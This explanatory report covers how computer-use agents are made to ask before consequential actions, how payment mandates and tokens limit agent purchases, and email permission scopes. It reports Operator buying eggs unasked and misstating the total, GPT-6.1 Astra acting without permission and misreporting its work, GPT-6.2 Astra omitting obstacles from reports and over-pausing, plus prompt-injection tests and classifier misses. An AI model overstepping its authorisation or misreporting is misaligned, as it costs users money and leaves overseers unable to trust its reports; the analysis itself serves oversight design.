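Randomness in the model could explain some of the variation between runs, and a developer can remove much of it by making the model always take the most likely token. The researchers tried this with three smaller open models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Results still varied between runs, presumably because small differences on the screen led the model to take different actions.

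Giving the agent the same plan in every run didn't reliably help either. Qwen returned to roughly its original level, OpenCUA stayed above its starting level, and UI-TARS lost most of its earlier gain. A plan in a prompt constrains the model much less than a workflow does, because the model still chooses every click and can depart from the plan.

Clearer instructions helped all three stronger models, but the gains were larger than an ordinary user could achieve, because GPT-5 wrote the clarifications after reading the benchmark's scoring scripts. For the spreadsheet task, the new wording specified the exact file, the six columns and the web page to use, and success rose from 0% to 100%. Users who know what they want can supply that kind of detail.

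Other clarifications compensated for errors in the benchmark. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its faulty script accepted exactly three, so the clarified instruction asked for three. The researchers also corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had become impossible and five gave away the answer.

The feedback has the same limitation. When Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", it changed the setting with that name, but the script checked a different one. The simulated user then supplied the technical name of the other setting, which a real user wouldn't have known. The font example is more realistic. GPT-5 changed the default font for the open document, the simulated user explained that the change should apply to all future documents, and the second attempt succeeded. This suggests an agent should ask what "default"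 means before it starts.

The researchers also had a model compare successful and failed runs and write advice for the next attempt. After two rounds of this, added to the clearer instructions, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Kimi's share rose from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. Writing the advice required knowing for certain which runs had succeeded, and a company would have to determine that itself.

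### One run or a daily run

The average success rate is the relevant figure for someone who runs a task once. On short jobs like those in OSWorld, the best models now succeed more than four times in five. On a job that would take a person an hour or two, the most likely result is partly finished work, and the user has to find out which part is wrong. A partial score of 70% can therefore save the user less than 70% of the effort.

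Failed runs add to the cost of each completed task. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per long task, or roughly $350 for each one it completed. GPT-5.5 cost $25.50 per task, or about $200 per completed task. Newer systems can be much cheaper. Simular, another co-author of the benchmark, reports $15.70 per task and 28.25% full completion for its agent on Steel.dev's tracker, or about $56 per completed task.

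A finished task can also have side effects, which a user who checks only the requested result would miss. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* published a software project with a secret access key still inside it. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a disk with 398 megabytes free.

Someone who wants the same task done every morning needs to know whether the agent can complete it reliably. Agent S3 with GPT-5 had about a 36% chance of completing a randomly chosen task ten times out of ten. If the task succeeds in three trial runs, the chance that it succeeds in all ten should rise to roughly four in five, because 45.4% of tasks passed three runs and about 36% passed ten. This is only an estimate, since the two figures come from separate experiments.

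A model that completes a task in all ten trials may still be too unreliable for a year of daily use. If its true success rate is 90%, it will fail about twice in a month of 20 working days. At 99%, about one month in five would include a failure. Tasks that work only sometimes cause the most trouble, because they can work in a demonstration and fail the following week, possibly without any sign on the screen.

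A daily task is also the easiest kind to automate without the screen. Its steps repeat, so a developer can replace the clicks with an API call where one exists, or with a script that checks the final state. If the task can only be done through the screen, the developer needs to repeat the trial runs whenever the page changes, since even new icons and a different wallpaper made Claude less consistent.

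## How an agent is made to stop and ask

A user who checks an agent's work may find that it emailed the wrong person, but only after the email has been sent. For actions that can't be undone, developers use a confirmation, which pauses the software until a person approves the specific action. The pause helps only if it comes at the right moment and the person notices what is wrong.

### Which actions need approval

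An agent that asked before every click would take longer than doing the job by hand. Developers therefore sort actions by how easily the user can reverse them, how much harm a mistake would do and who else it would affect. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes such a policy for Operator, the company's browser agent. The policy breaks a user's task, such as buying shoes, into actions, such as searching, going to the checkout and paying, and requires a safeguard for paying.

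*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. They required Operator to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

The last column below gives Operator's rules at launch. The two middle columns are rough illustrations of the criteria.

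| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Who else does it affect? | Operator's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shoes or put them in a cart | Yes, at no cost | Nobody | Go ahead |
| Delete a calendar event | Often, if they notice | Anyone invited | Ask first |
| Buy the shoes | Usually, by returning them | The shop | Ask first |
| Send an email | No | The recipient | Ask first, while the user watches |
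| Enter a password or card number | Only by changing it | Possibly the card issuer | Hand the browser to the user |
| Make a bank transfer | Rarely | The payee | Refuse |

An action's name is often not enough to classify it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public site could leak it. Location also matters for edits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely, because version control keeps the old text, but checks edits elsewhere.

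### Three places to enforce a confirmation

Before an agent buys the ticket in the earlier train-booking request, the model, the scaffold or the train company could each require a person's approval.

Developers can train a model to ask the user before any action it identifies as consequential. The user sees a message such as "I found the 9:14 on Tuesday for £48. Shall I buy it?", usually next to the web page. This can work on sites that the developer never anticipated, because the model can recognise a payment button it has not seen before. It fails when the model doesn't recognise that a click has consequences, or when a prompt injection causes it to carry on. The model also writes the question from its own reading of the page, so if it has misread Thursday as Tuesday, the question will contain the same mistake.

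The scaffold, the code that executes tool calls, can hold a call until the user approves it. It can apply a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every use of the booking tool, or use a second model to decide which calls need approval. The user sees the call itself, including the actual date and price, and the agent can't skip the pause.

A rule of this kind works only when the call makes clear what the agent is doing. In computer use, a call may be only a left click at a certain position, so a rule based on the tool's name can't tell a purchase from the closing of a pop-up. Similarly, on the command line, permission to run Python covers almost anything a Python program can do. A monitor that reads the screen can catch some of what these rules miss. Operator had one that paused the run when it detected a possible prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 76 of 77 planted attempts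 and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

An outside service, such as a train company or the user's bank, can refuse to complete a purchase until the user approves it, for example because the payment is large or the login comes from an unfamiliar device. The user sees the service's own record of the amount and payee, often on a phone, so an error in the model or the scaffold can't change what the user sees. The service can also limit the agent's access, for example by capping its spending or letting it write drafts but not send them.

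The service doesn't prompt the user about anything it treats as routine, and it may not detect that an agent is involved. Among 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent that can read the user's inbox might also defeat the purpose of an emailed security code by fetching it.

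### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator asked for confirmation mostly because it was trained to. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 requests like those it expected from users, and the model made 13 mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

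After training, the model stopped to ask before actions like these. When a user told it to delete every email under one label, for example, it selected the emails and then asked whether to proceed. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode for passwords and payment details. The user types them into the browser, and Operator does not collect or screenshot what is typed. On sensitive sites such as email, a watch mode paused the run whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions and decisions about job applications. In a test with synthetic examples, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

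ChatGPT agent, which added Deep Research and a command line to Operator's browser in July 2025, kept these measures. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* lists takeover mode among the agent's launch safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds that once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run.

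OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. It measured recall, the share of required confirmations that the model actually asked for. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May 2025 after replacing Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3. The July system card gives results for ChatGPT agent and new figures for both versions of Operator.

| Model | Recall when first reported | Recall in the July comparison |
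|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o (January) | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 (May) | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The two Operator figures fell by one or two points between reports, about as much as the models differ from each other, so the table shows no clear progress over those six months. OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real failures.

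ChatGPT agent did better on the actions that matter most. It asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to who can edit a document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases these figures are based on. A perfect score on 50 transactions, for example, would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

In one category, high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, the refusal rate fell from 98% for the o3 version of Operator to 89% for ChatGPT agent. If the agent doesn't refuse a task, it may still ask the user to confirm it, so each safeguard partly compensates for the other's failures.

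Recall does not penalize needless questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its users would soon stop reading the questions.

### The arithmetic of a missed confirmation

A model with 91% recall will, on average, fail to ask before nine of every 100 consequential actions. If the misses are independent, a task with ten such actions has a 61% chance of including at least one miss, since 1 − 0.91^10 = 0.61.

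Most of those unapproved actions will do no harm, because most will be what the user wanted. Asking doesn't prevent every error either, because the person may approve a mistake. Let *N* be the number of consequential actions, *e* the share that are wrong, *r* the recall, and *c* the share of errors that the person catches when asked. The expected number of errors that go through is

N × e × (1 − r × c)

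Suppose five of every 100 actions are wrong. This rate is illustrative, although Operator without safeguards made five hard-to-reverse mistakes in 100 requests. The table shows how many of the five errors go through.

| | Person catches all errors | Person catches half | Person catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks 91% of the time | 0.45 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Model always asks | 0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

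Perfect recall barely improves the result unless people read carefully. The formula also gives a slightly optimistic result because it treats the model's mistakes and its failures to ask as unrelated. A model that misreads a page may both click the wrong button and fail to recognise that the click matters.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Its calculation gives a figure that high only if people catch nearly every mistake they are shown.

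### Whether people read what they approve

The last column of the table uses a rate from a 2026 experiment on Claude Code. Claude Code normally prompted users before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because they could be approving the 97% of commands that are safe and rejecting the other 3%. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what the testers knew was a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared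 after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so the two together would have blocked 943. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. People may be more careful when their own files are at risk, and perhaps when they are asked about a £48 ticket rather than a line of code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier beats manual review.

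Its data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

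Many people also turn the prompts off. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the increase as trust building gradually. It adds that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

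### Fewer questions at better moments

People do seem to engage with some requests for approval. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of the plans. They may reject many for reasons of taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. A plan is also easier to judge than one command among hundreds, and it takes little effort to change before the work begins. But approving a plan can't cover actions the agent decides on later, so the riskiest steps still need their own check.

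Claude Code's auto mode hands most of that checking to software. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a classifier compares the tool call with what the user has asked for. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It doesn't see web pages or other tool results either, so text planted there can't reach it directly. When an action is blocked, the agent has to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user, so users get questions mainly when something unusual is happening.

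The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

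Automatic review can also reduce the damage from prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack several coding agents with 72 hidden instructions, ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves. The test excluded the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

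In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How other products handle approval

Claude Code lets the user choose manual approval, auto mode or no prompts, unless an administrator has fixed the choice. Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site, and a user who wants to take one has to switch modes or run the command themselves.

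Google's Gemini Enterprise leaves more to whoever builds the agent. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues listed it among the workflow builders whose deployed agents can run without human involvement, so an employee affected by a run may never be asked about it. Google's ordinary Gemini chat, by contrast, carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next message.

Approval requirements varied among the 30 products in the Index. Three, all developer tools, required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments, and five products offered some form of watch mode. Perplexity's Comet had no approval gates comparable to ChatGPT Agent's. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without it.

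An agent may ask the user for input without giving the user a veto. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent needs the user's input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, but when it asks only for feedback, it can in some cases continue without a reply. A way to stop the run matters in such cases, and 20 of the 30 products documented one. Four had no documented stop option even though they ran autonomously.

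### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Better models aren't automatically better at asking permission. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

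The same model had become less likely to give up on a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how hard it is to train for both qualities. An agent that is blocked should try another way to finish the task if the user would approve of it, and stop if the user would not. Training that rewards finished tasks favours persistence unless it also penalises actions the user would not approve of. The news reports give no rates for the model's behaviour, so it can't be compared with the 91% for ChatGPT agent.

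Test results differ even for a released model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the version before the one it shelved, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. A model could plausibly respect limits in ordinary office work and still overstep them in a security exercise.

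Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This also weakens confirmations, because someone who approves the next step based on such a report lacks information they need.

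GPT-6.2 Astra may also stop too readily. OpenAI's developer guide warns that it can propose a step and wait for approval when the user's intent is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The guide suggests telling the model to make reasonable assumptions that the user can reverse, state them and keep working. The model should ask when the scope changes substantially, when it is stuck, when a decision belongs to the user, and before anything irreversible or destructive. Developers can also add a tool that lets it ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. These prompt instructions rely on the model to recognise an irreversible step. A developer who knows in advance which calls are irreversible can also have the scaffold pause them for approval.

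## Authorising a payment that an agent makes

In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator bought a carton of eggs that its user had only asked it to find. The user, columnist Geoffrey Fowler, describes the test in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked for the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave Operator his address and his logins for grocery services. Operator found a carton for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

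The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service fees, a tip, a priority fee and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 7 February.

The details come from one user, Fowler, who had to reconstruct some of them, but OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It gave no cause, but said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements. Fowler had allowed Operator to add eggs to a cart, which may have made it unclear whether he wanted it to compare prices or place an order, but Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase.

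That confirmation should have caught the error, and no other safeguard stopped the purchase. Operator's takeover mode kept card numbers private while a user typed them, but Instacart already had Fowler's card on file. Watch mode applied to sensitive sites such as email and banking. The card issuer let the order through and sent its alert after the charge. Even a confirmation might have misled Fowler, because Operator had the total wrong and could have asked him to approve $19.68.

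### One purchase from request to receipt

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular pair of gold trainers. The purchase goes through six stages, and a person can intervene at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product choice | The agent compares listings and picks a pair | Choose from a shortlist | Time |
| Basket | The agent adds the shoes, size and delivery option | Review the basket | Nothing yet, but extras carry over into the total |
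| Merchant and total | The shop sets the final price, including fees | Approve the shop, the items and the total | Nothing, if the person notices it now |
| Credentials | The agent or user supplies a card or a substitute for it | Type the card number or unlock a wallet | Possible misuse of the card elsewhere |
| Bank's approval | The card issuer checks for funds and signs of fraud | Approve the payment in the bank's app | Money on hold until the shop or bank releases it |
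| Settlement and receipt | The shop collects the money and confirms the order | Compare the receipt with the request | A return, a refund claim or the full price |

The best place for a mandatory approval is the third stage, where the total is final and no money has moved. A bank's prompt comes later and usually contains less information. It can show that Instacart is requesting $31.43, but not that another shop had a carton for less than half the price.

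The simplest way to protect the credentials is to have the user type them, as in takeover mode, so that planted text on a web page can't make the model reveal a card number. But this protection ends if the shop saves the card, because anyone or anything logged in to the account may then be able to order without the number, as Operator did. A user who wants an agent only to compare prices is safer removing saved cards first or keeping the agent logged out.

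### A token for one purchase

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe tried to limit what a saved card can do. They launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy from American Etsy sellers inside the chat (Fortune, 2025). It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which the two companies developed together. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the payment step.

1. The user checks out with a card saved in ChatGPT.
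2. OpenAI sends the card details and a set of limits to the shop's payment processor.
3. The processor returns a token, a code that stands in for the card number.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which uses it to take the payment.

The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lets a shop called Acme charge up to $100, once, for a specific checkout, before the end of 2025. If Acme raises the price to $105, the charge should fail. A thief who copies the payment token can't spend it at another shop.

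These limits protect the user from the shop and from thieves, but much less from the agent. OpenAI's software sets them, and none of the required fields contains proof that the user agreed. The processor can check a signature to confirm that the request came from OpenAI, but it has to trust that OpenAI got the user's approval. If the software requested a $31.43 token for eggs without that approval, the token would still be valid. The design therefore depends on a checkout screen that won't proceed until the user approves.

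OpenAI removed the original version of Instant Checkout from ChatGPT on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI said later that month that this version had lacked flexibility, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

The reported reasons were commercial. According to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, Shopify's president said only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's site. Gap was still planning checkout inside the chat.

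The token remained available after the March announcement. OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, as TechInformed noted, and the payment companies Adyen and Checkout.com have both published versions of the token. For most ChatGPT shoppers, though, final approval moved back to the shop's own page, where the shop itself displays the total.

### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds the proof of consent that the token request lacks. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. The signature is a code calculated from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails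 if even one character of the record has changed.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment processor, the wallet provider that holds the user's card, and sometimes the card network.

If the user is present, a purchase works like this.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed offer with the items and price.
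2. A "trusted surface", such as a phone's wallet app, shows the user the offer and the payment. It has to be ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its offer, and the processor checks the payment mandate before the payment goes through. Both return signed receipts.

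If the user will be absent, they sign limits in advance, called open mandates in AP2, instead of an exact order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Before the user leaves, the agent must state what it thinks the user wants, and the user approves this. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that exact order. The shop, wallet provider and processor then check the order against the limits the user signed.

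AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must do all the checks, and the agent never has access to the user's signing key. An injected instruction might still make the agent choose bad shoes, but it can't raise the spending limit.

### A changed price or merchant

The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* authorises up to $200, payable only to a shop called Demo Merchant, and expires after an hour. The linked checkout mandate allows one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9. The agent finds them for $199 and signs an order.

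AP2 counts in cents, so the payment check is:

0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000

The payee is on the list and the hour isn't up, so the payment can proceed. If the shop had raised the price to $209 before the agent ordered, the check would have failed because 20,900 is more than 20,000. The table compares this with a purchase in which the user is present and signs the exact $199 offer.

| Order | User absent, limits signed | User present, $199 offer signed |
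|---|---|---|
| $199 from Demo Merchant | Accepted | Accepted |
| Price rises to $199.50 | Accepted, once the agent signs the new offer | Rejected until the user signs again |
| Price rises to $209 | Rejected, over the limit | Rejected until the user signs again |
| $199 from another shop | Rejected, not on the list | Rejected until the user signs again |
| A different shoe from Demo Merchant for $199 | Rejected, not an approved item | Rejected until the user signs again |

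When the user has signed an exact offer, even a 50-cent price change invalidates the authorisation, because each mandate contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the shop's signed offer, and a new price produces a different hash. If the authorisation is rejected while the user is away, the shop or wallet provider can bring the user back to approve the exact order.

The wallet provider and processor check the money, but only the shop checks the product, so a dishonest shop on the approved list could skip its check and send something else. It couldn't collect more than $200, though, and the signed records would be evidence against it.

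Another gap is that AP2 lets wallet providers and networks decide whether to reject overlapping orders. It forbids an agent to approve a second order under the same mandate until the agent has received a rejection for the first. But if the agent's safeguards failed and nobody else intervened, two $199 orders might go through on one $200 mandate. For purchases that are meant to repeat, the user can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments.

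The documentation is also inconsistent about the unit of the amount limit. It defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but one example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read the trainers' limit of 20,000 as dollars would allow purchases up to 100 times the intended limit.

Even a perfect check can enforce only limits that someone has written down. If Fowler had signed a mandate for a dozen eggs from Instacart at up to $35, the $31.43 order would have passed, although the eggs weren't the cheapest. But he asked for a price comparison and signed no mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. The documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires a mandate-based checkout to fail if the mandates are missing. Operator used Instacart's ordinary website, where no such rule applied. An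 agent that clicks through a normal checkout with a saved card can bypass both AP2 and OpenAI's tokens.

AP2 was still under development in 2026. Its first version covered only purchases made with the user present, and version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent. Google has handed the specification to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups are continuing its development. AP2's documentation describes fully delegated purchases as something for the near future, and its sample agents use simulated payment providers.

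### Consent under EU and US law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. Most online payments also need strong customer authentication, which means the customer has to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the bank must also link the approval to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid.

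AP2's mode for users who are present fits this rule well, because the user sees and signs the exact amount and payee. The mode for absent users fits badly, because a $200 limit is not a specific amount. A bank might rely on an exemption, such as those for online payments of up to €30 or for payments it assesses as low risk. It might also treat the purchase as one that the shop initiates under an earlier agreement, as with some subscriptions. Otherwise it would have to ask the user to approve the final amount, which requires the user to be present.

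If a payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A customer whose bank didn't require strong authentication bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank can't prove that the customer consented just by showing that someone used the card. But a customer who gives an agent their banking passwords may be breaking the duty to keep them safe, and gross negligence can make the customer liable for the whole loss.

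The United States has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication for consumer payments. Its rules focus on who bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the customer. A customer whose debit card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and generally at most $500 if they take longer. If the card was not stolen, the customer owes nothing for an unauthorised transfer reported within 60 days of the statement that lists it.

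Fowler's purchase was on a credit card, so a separate rule, Regulation Z, would apply. It limits the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and its official commentary generally removes that liability for online orders made with only the card's details. Regulation Z's test is harder for the customer in one way, because it also recognises apparent authority, which means a purchase can count as authorised if the customer's behaviour reasonably led others to believe that the buyer had permission.

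### When the user authorised the agent but not the purchase

The limits on liability apply only if the payment counts as unauthorised, and it is far from clear whether it does when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the person making it the card or another means of access to the account. According to the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker exceeds their authority, the customer is fully liable for that person's transfers until telling the bank to stop accepting them. For example, a customer who lends a neighbour a debit card to buy eggs may also have to pay for a television the neighbour buys with it.

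It is unclear how this rule applies to an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is a tool, like a browser, the bank could argue that the customer initiated the transfer. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the bank could instead rely on the exclusion for people who were given access.

Even under the debit card rules, Fowler could reasonably have replied that he gave Operator a shop login to compare prices, and that a shop login isn't obviously a means of access to a bank account. But the eggs arrived at his door, so a bank could say that he benefited from the purchase. A victim of prompt injection would probably have a stronger case, since an unauthorised outsider caused the payment and the victim may have received nothing. The bank could still point out that the attacker never held the card and only influenced software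 that the customer had chosen to use.

The same problem arises in European law, where the question is whether the customer consented. A customer who told an agent to compare prices didn't consent to an order, but one who told it to "get some eggs" arguably did, even if they expected a lower price. If a customer authorised a card payment without specifying the exact amount, the directive lets them claim a refund within eight weeks, provided the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. It is uncertain how that would work with a signed limit of $200, because a shop could argue that the customer should have expected any price up to the limit.

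Mandates could establish what the user agreed to without determining who bears the loss from a disputed payment. The AP2 specification describes them as evidence to help card networks assign responsibility, but does not cover how disputes are handled. If the agent stayed within the signed limits, the user would struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Depending on the contract, the user might still have a claim against the agent's provider if the agent chose badly. Under OpenAI's token scheme, the shop and its payment processor remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment. A shop that filled the order correctly could therefore lose the money because of an agent's mistake.

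The directive's consent and authentication rules still applied in late 2026, although EU negotiators had provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the directive. Returning the goods is often easier than arguing about whether the payment was authorised. Online shoppers in the EU can usually cancel a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, which would cover the trainers but not goods that spoil quickly, such as eggs.

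## Email: reading, drafting and sending

Unlike many purchases, an email can't be undone once it has arrived. Gmail's "undo" button works only during the few seconds before the message is sent. An email also goes out in the user's name, so the recipient will normally treat any price or promise in it as the user's own. Reading the inbox is risky too, because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model by sending a message.

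### Four permissions

An email agent might be able to read, draft, send and delete messages. Reading gives the model access to private information and exposes it to text written by strangers. Digital Trends' *Claude can now reply to and send Gmail messages on your behalf* points out that a draft has no effect until someone sends it, so the user can still correct it. Any harm from deleting falls mostly on the user, who can usually recover messages from the trash.

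A cautious user might want an agent that can read and draft but not send. Gmail has no permission that fits. The list that Google publishes for developers includes these:

| Permission | Read | Draft | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash |
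| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |

An app can get permission to send email without permission to draft it, but not the reverse. Microsoft treats sending as a separate permission, Mail.Send, according to documentation from Nylas, a company that connects apps to mailboxes.

With Gmail, the software between the model and the mailbox has to enforce a drafts-only limit. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool for creating drafts in Google's own connector for AI models needs one of three permissions, all of which also allow sending. But Drag's *Gmail MCP Server* reported that none of the connector's ten tools in July 2026 could send or delete, so the model couldn't send email even though the connector's permission allowed it.

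This protects the user from the model's mistakes, but not from someone who steals the connector's login token. The company behind a connector can also add a send tool later without a new permission from Google. ChatGPT asks for gmail.modify, according to Notebookcheck, so any drafts-only limit there depends on OpenAI's software too. OpenAI lets workspace administrators switch off individual actions, so a company could allow drafting and disable sending.

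### What assistants do by default

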